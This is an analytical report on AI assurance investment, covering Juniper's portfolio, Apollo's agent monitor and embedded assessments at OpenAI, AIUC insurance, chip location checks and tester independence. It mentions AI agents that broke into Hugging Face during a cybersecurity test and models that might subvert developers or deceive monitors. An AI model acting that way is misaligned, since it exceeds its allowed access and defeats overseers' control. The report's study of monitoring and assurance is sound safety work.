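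The investors' money went towards products, chiefly Watcher, which monitors and controls AI agents as they work. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* puts its use at trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) a month, at fast-growing companies that build agents and at multinationals. Watcher is close in subject to the monitors that the AI Safety Fund paid Apollo to develop. Watcher also fits DNV's idea of assurance as a "continuous, adaptive, system-wide, and evidence-based process" better than a single test before launch does.

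### Apollo and Goodfire inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI chose its first four embedded assessors, outside organisations that work within a developer and see material it normally keeps private. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Juniper has invested in two of the four, and those two have quite different jobs.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees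 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Goodfire will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The definition of assurance includes communicating the result, and Apollo's assignment fits that part much better. Goodfire's work could still do more than Apollo's to make the models safe, because its findings go straight to the people who can change them.

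Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but complains that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give assessors the same access as employees. Apollo had argued for such access itself only weeks earlier. Apollo Research's *Our blog* summarises its reasoning: tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. (In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in an August 2026 investigation.)

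### AIUC: a standard, an audit and an insurance policy

AIUC certifies and insures AI agents. F4 Fund's *Seven Stars Ventures portfolio*, a directory page, says AIUC aims to help large companies adopt agents and that its standard is called AIUC-1.

In such an arrangement, the standard lists what an agent and its operator must do, the audit checks whether they do it, and the policy pays if the agent causes a loss anyway. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to issue refunds. An insurer that knows nothing about the agent estimates a 5 percent chance of a $2 million loss each year, or an expected loss of $100,000. The standard requires a cap on refunds and human approval for unusual ones. After an audit confirms that both work, the insurer lowers its estimate to 2 percent, or $40,000. It can then cut the annual premium by up to $60,000 without being worse off, and the full cut would more than cover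 a $25,000 audit within a year.

The standard makes auditors check the same things, so the insurer can compare their reports. Because of the audit, the insurer doesn't have to take the retailer's word. Claims also improve the standard over time, because each may reveal a missing requirement.

The two percentages are the weak point, because AI agents have a short claims history and run on models that developers replace every few months. Car insurers, by contrast, can estimate risk from millions of past accidents. A lot also depends on whether AIUC bears part of the losses, because otherwise it collects the fee for the certificate and risks only its reputation.

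### Lucid Computing and the location of a chip

Lucid Computing specialises in verifying location. A government that restricts exports of AI chips wants to know where the chips end up, and a hospital may have to keep patients' data in one country. Superscout does not describe the verification method, but the general problem has a well-known solution based on timing.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes time t, the distance d to the chip obeys

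d ≤ (200 km per millisecond × t) / 2

A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within about 100 kilometres of the server. Detours in the cable and slow processing lengthen the measured time, so they can make the chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a limit of 1,000 kilometres, an area that in Europe could include a dozen countries. Measurements from several servers in different places can narrow the area.

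The limit holds only if the signal travels by fibre and the key stays in the chip. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 kilometres for a millisecond. Someone who copied the key to a machine near the server could defeat the check.

The result is solid evidence about hardware and may matter a great deal for security, but it doesn't show how a model running on the chip behaves.

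### The testing companies

Haize Labs, Andon Labs and Gray Swan fit the definition of assurance most easily, because each tests how AI systems behave. Security testers try to make a system break its rules before an attacker does. They record which attempts succeed, the developer fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again. A good report also states what the testers did not try, since passing shows only that the system withstood the kinds of attack they tried.

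### How broadly Juniper reads its remit

The remaining companies are harder to classify. Alien verifies the identity of people and AI agents. A shop can then learn whose agent placed an order and whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but not whether the agent is reliable. Workshop Labs builds private AI for people and organisations with sensitive data. Privacy is part of security, so a private AI system is a safer product, but it gives customers evidence of that safety only if they can check the privacy for themselves.

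Softmax's alignment research aims to change how AI systems behave, but someone would still have to measure whether it worked. Musubi uses AI to moderate content rather than inspecting AI itself. FutureSearch's forecasts could help an insurer or regulator decide which AI risks to investigate first. But most questions that people pay forecasters to answer have nothing to do with AI safety, and a forecasting company that checks its system's accuracy is only doing what any careful software company does.

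On a strict reading of the definition, five of the twelve companies are in assurance: Apollo, AIUC, Haize, Andon and Gray Swan. Goodfire is partly in assurance because it monitors models, but it also retrains them and uses them for science. Its search for signs of Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model, for example, has little to do with assurance. Juniper's 2024 term, AI assurance technology, is much broader and includes alignment, security and digital authentication. It covers the rest of Goodfire's safety work, as well as Softmax, Alien, Workshop Labs and Lucid, and excludes only Musubi and FutureSearch.

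Juniper therefore seems to invest according to the broader term. The Superscout directory is the source for the three companies that fit that term most loosely, Musubi, FutureSearch and Softmax. If it is wrong about them, the fund is more focused than it looks. But Alien and Workshop Labs are confirmed investments, and neither mainly sells evidence about how an AI system behaves.

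## What investors' money can and cannot do for AI safety

Juniper is one of several funds that invest in AI safety companies, and some of the others have backed the same companies as Juniper. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund (SAIF), which has a similarly wide remit. In *Accelerating Safely*, he invited founders working on alignment and interpretability, as well as forecasting, early warning of new pathogens and tools for negotiating treaties.

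SAIF invests $100,000 in each startup, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. Under its contract, a simple agreement for future equity, the money converts into shares when the startup next raises a full round. The share price is based on a valuation of no more than $10 million, so SAIF gets about 1 percent of the startup. If the new investors value the startup at $20 million, SAIF's shares are worth about $200,000.

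Halcyon Futures began as a non-profit and later added a venture fund. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick* that he left a large venture firm partly because he considered venture investment a "really narrow tool" for a global problem. The non-profit can also pay for research, policy work and public communication.

Other funds treat safety as one interest among several. Lionheart Ventures invests in AI and mental health technology, according to St Anne's College's *Lionheart Ventures*. Mythos Ventures describes its team as generalists who analyse AI risks before investing. Its first investments included a maker of stone-carving robots and a property valuation service. It planned investments of $100,000 to $2 million each, according to Best of AI's *Mythos Ventures grabs $14M for inaugural fund to invest in AI* (2023), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

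Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started Mozilla Ventures with $35 million of its own money to back startups that share its values, such as privacy (Mozilla, 2022). In *Backing bold ideas*, the fund's managing director, Nanabhay, counts more than 45 investments, including the AI governance companies Credo AI and Holistic AI and the AI insurer Armilla.

The largest of these funds is the Anthology Fund, a partnership between Menlo Ventures and Anthropic. Menlo supplies its $100 million, and Anthropic lists "trust and safety tooling" as one of the fund's five main areas. Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation* puts the smallest investment at $100,000. By August 2025 the fund had backed more than 30 companies, including a voice dictation service, a maker of AI for tax teams and Goodfire, according to Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025).

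| Fund | Focus | Stage | Cheque | Size and backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper Fund II | AI assurance | Pre-seed, seed | $100,000 to $1.5 million (Fitz's stated range) | $25 million target; DNV, others unnamed |
| Safe AI Fund | AI safety and security | Before seed | $100,000 | Undisclosed |
| Halcyon | AI safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity | Mostly first or second round | Not stated | Not stated |
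| Lionheart | AI, mental health | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mythos | AI in general | Pre-seed, seed | $100,000 to $2 million | $14 million; Metaplanet, Delphi Ventures, The Operating Group and individuals |
| Mozilla Ventures | Responsible technology | Seed to Series A | Not stated | $35 million at first; Mozilla |
| Anthology Fund | AI in general | Pre-seed to Series A | $100,000 and up | $100 million; Menlo Ventures |

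The gaps make it impossible to rank the specialist funds by size or calculate Juniper's share of the venture money going into AI safety. Ralston declined to tell McKay how much SAIF had raised, from whom, or how many startups it would back. The published totals are also a poor guide to safety spending, because the three largest funds with known totals, apart from Juniper's, invest in many companies unrelated to safety.

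Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* names Lucid Computing and AIUC among SAIF's investments, and Superscout lists both as Juniper companies. Halcyon also backed AIUC and took part in Goodfire's seed round. This overlap makes it harder to tell what Juniper's money changes. Apollo Research had more offers than it wanted for its seed round, so it could probably have raised the same sum without Juniper. An investor makes more difference by finding a founder nobody else is ready to back.

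### Finding founders early

Juniper's mentoring stream in the MATS research programme gives it a chance to do that. MATS says the stream suits a range of people, including machine-learning researchers who want to put their results to use and engineers with a background in security or very young startups. Judgement and independence matter more than experience. Juniper draws its list of open problems from what it sees across the assurance field, so fellows who choose one benefit from its contacts. The list may also steer them towards problems that can support a company.

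Other investors also look for founders at MATS. Ralston is a mentor there, according to MATS's *Geoff Ralston*, and Halcyon has its own stream. According to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, fellows in that stream who want to build a product have complete freedom over what they make. Halcyon also wants fellows to search its database of thousands of contacts for people to match with companies it has backed.

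Halcyon also sometimes pays people to leave their jobs. Eric Ho was running a company called RippleMatch when Halcyon offered career grants to him and the colleague who became his co-founder. They quit, met AI researchers at a Halcyon retreat, chose to work on interpretability and founded Goodfire. An ordinary venture fund could not easily have supported them during this period, because there was no company yet to own shares in. McCormick estimates that a quarter to a third of his fund's investments have followed a similar path. Juniper offers advice at this stage, but there is no public record of it making such grants.

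### What grants pay for

Investors have even less reason to pay for research that never leads to a company. *AI Safety Fund*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a grant programme of more than $10 million, launched in October 2023 with money from the Forum's four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic donors. In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The average grant was a little over $450,000, close to the $500,000 that Fitz gives as his preferred investment size.

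One grant went to Morgan State University to compare how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Governments and developers can use such a comparison to learn how much a model would help an attacker. Once the university publishes the result, anyone can use it for free, so a shareholder would have nothing to sell. The University of Toronto received a grant to study how penalties regulate the behaviour of groups of AI agents, and this research is just as hard to turn into a product.

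Governments are a third source of money. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). That is about $88 million, or three and a half times what Juniper hopes to raise for the whole life of Fund II.

### The case for commercial safety work

*AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post from Apart Research, compares more than $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. Donors are unlikely to close that gap, but companies with something to sell might narrow it. Goodfire's $150 million Series B was about fifteen times the original size of the AI Safety Fund. If such companies succeed, their founders and early employees can use their gains to fund more safety work, as *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* points out.

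However, money may not stay scarce. EA Funds, a grantmaker, expects donors to give far more in the near future and thinks there are too few organisations to use the money. If EA Funds is right, Juniper's help in starting organisations could be worth more than its cash.

A company that keeps paying for a monitoring tool probably finds it useful, whereas a grantmaker has to estimate the value of research from a proposal. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* calls making money "a useful proxy for the goal", though not the goal itself. It also argues that companies can grow more easily than non-profits, and notes that Apollo Research and Elicit, an AI research assistant in Mythos's portfolio, began as non-profits and later created for-profit companies to scale up.

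The field needs to grow. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the most advanced AI. If every leading developer had asked for the most thorough kind of audit, these organisations could not have met the demand.

### Everyday failures and severe ones

Growth helps less if companies grow by solving the wrong problems. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* advises founders to try a non-profit first, because customers want something that improves their own lives immediately and usually don't care whether it improves the world. Donors also pull an organisation towards their own preferences, but most at least want to improve the world.

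Feedback from customers has the same bias. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month. If they damage a file in one task out of a thousand, this happens ten times a month, and the company soon learns whether its monitoring tool catches the problem. If they do something catastrophic in one task out of ten million, this happens about once in 83 years, so the company can't learn from experience whether the tool would catch it. A tool that would miss the catastrophe could sell just as well as one that would catch it.

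Insurance is no exception, even though insurers' business is covering rare losses, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $50 million, the insurer loses $50 million whether the agent does $50 million of damage or $50 billion. The premium therefore gives the client no additional reason to guard against the larger loss.

*The case for AGI safety products*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, replies that some products can be profitable and also meaningfully increase the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. It puts Goodfire, AIUC and Gray Swan in this category. For example, a customer may buy a monitor for AI agents because agents delete files by mistake, and the revenue also pays for the logs, software and expert staff needed to catch an agent that deceives people on purpose.

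This is plausible for monitoring, but only if the company also tests its product against deliberate deception, and few customers will ask it to do that. Where the product runs also matters. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at OpenAI, and a monitor installed at a bank or a retailer could not have stopped them. Ralston, who has a financial interest in the commercial case, concedes that existential threats from misaligned AI are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". He thinks they require public investment, international cooperation and sustained research.

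### Tools that speed AI up

Assurance companies promise their customers that they can use AI sooner and more widely. McCormick calls safety and security "prerequisites to deployment", and describes how AI companies can overcome large customers' fear of liability by selling their agents with AIUC's insurance. DNV's Helle gives a similar reason for investing in Juniper. If assurance works as they hope, there will be more AI in use, which could increase the total harm even as each system becomes safer:

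H = N × h

The total harm that agents do in a year, H, is the number in use, N, times the average harm each one does, h. Suppose 1,000 agents do an average of $100 of harm each, for a total of $100,000. If assurance halves the harm per agent and customers respond by using three times as many agents, the total rises to $150,000, even though every customer has a safer product. Assurance reduces the total only if it cuts h by a larger factor than it raises N.

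Some safety tools also make AI more capable. For example, a method that reveals why a model gives wrong answers can help its developer build a better one.

One answer is that the extra speed is small compared with the gain in safety. A reply to critics of *AI safety needs startups*, an essay from the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, estimates that work on AI capabilities receives about 250 times as much money as safety. It argues that with so little going to safety, finding approaches that could do a great deal of good matters more than avoiding any that might do harm. Using the Apart post's figures of $250 million for safety and $67 billion for development, $10 million of work that serves both purposes equally would add 2 percent to safety spending and less than 0.01 percent to development spending.

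That calculation assumes that results are proportional to costs. A cheap discovery that every AI developer adopts could speed up the whole industry, so the argument is weakest for research on the models themselves. McCormick looks for projects that he would want to exist whether AI development sped up or slowed down. Lucid Computing's location checks easily meet that standard, because a government could use them to enforce limits on AI chips. It is less clear whether Goodfire's tools for redesigning models do.

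### Whether a paid tester can stay independent

A test result is worth little if the tester depends too heavily on the client's fees to publish bad news. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. In other fields, one client can typically provide no more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. An AI auditor with clients of equal size would need at least ten to meet the lower limit or seven to meet the higher one, and there may be too few leading AI developers for that. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could find other customers.

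Selling Watcher to companies that build agents could make Apollo less dependent on the developers whose models it tests. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to keep a strict boundary between assurance and other services. Apollo would find that harder if it sold Watcher to a developer whose models it was assessing.

Testers depend on developers for access as well as fees. Developers decide which outsiders see their unreleased models, and a tester that publishes an embarrassing finding may lose access to the next model, even if it is a non-profit that charges nothing. Grants can also come from developers. Four large AI developers helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, and the industry body they founded has managed it directly since the fund's independent administrator announced its own closure in 2025. Who controls payment and access therefore matters more than whether the tester is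 a company or a charity, which is the best reply to those who see for-profit testers as uniquely compromised.

Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditors instead. Because insurers lose money when an assessment is wrong, Brundage and colleagues think they deserve particular attention, but found little evidence on how well the alternatives work and recommended none of them. Two of the co-authors work for AIUC, which could benefit if insurers took on this role. Mandatory audits would also help, because a developer could reject one auditor but could not avoid being audited. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes partway by requiring signatories to undergo outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

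Partnership on AI proposes professional bodies for assurers, with public registers of members, complaints procedures and the power to expel. It also asks funders to build up independent assurance, especially in non-profit and public-interest settings, where a venture fund has little reason to invest.

Shareholders can also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A, and Menlo, which led the round, is a major investor in Anthropic. Menlo says the Anthology Fund makes some investments for their "strategic benefit to Anthropic", though it does not say whether Goodfire is one of them. Goodfire is now helping OpenAI monitor its training runs. Unless Anthropic has sold its shares, one of OpenAI's main rivals therefore owns part of a company that works with OpenAI's private material. If Goodfire assessed Anthropic's models, it would be judging a shareholder's product.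 There is no evidence that Anthropic has misused its position, but Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose any such ties.

A testing startup that succeeds can also lose its independence. Juniper must eventually sell its shares, and the highest bidder may be an AI developer, as OpenAI's reported interest in Goodfire suggests. Such a sale could rescue a small fund's returns, but it could also make the startup part of a company it had assessed.

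Critics of for-profit safety work often point to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement by 2024. *AI safety needs startups* replies that there are too few examples of safety startups drifting from their mission to call it a structural flaw. But most of these startups are a few years old, and few have had to choose between their mission and a very large sum of money.

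Juniper's own investors also profit when its companies do well. DNV is the only publicly known investor in Fund II, so someone who relies on a test by one of the fund's companies cannot check whether an AI developer has a financial interest in the tester through the fund.
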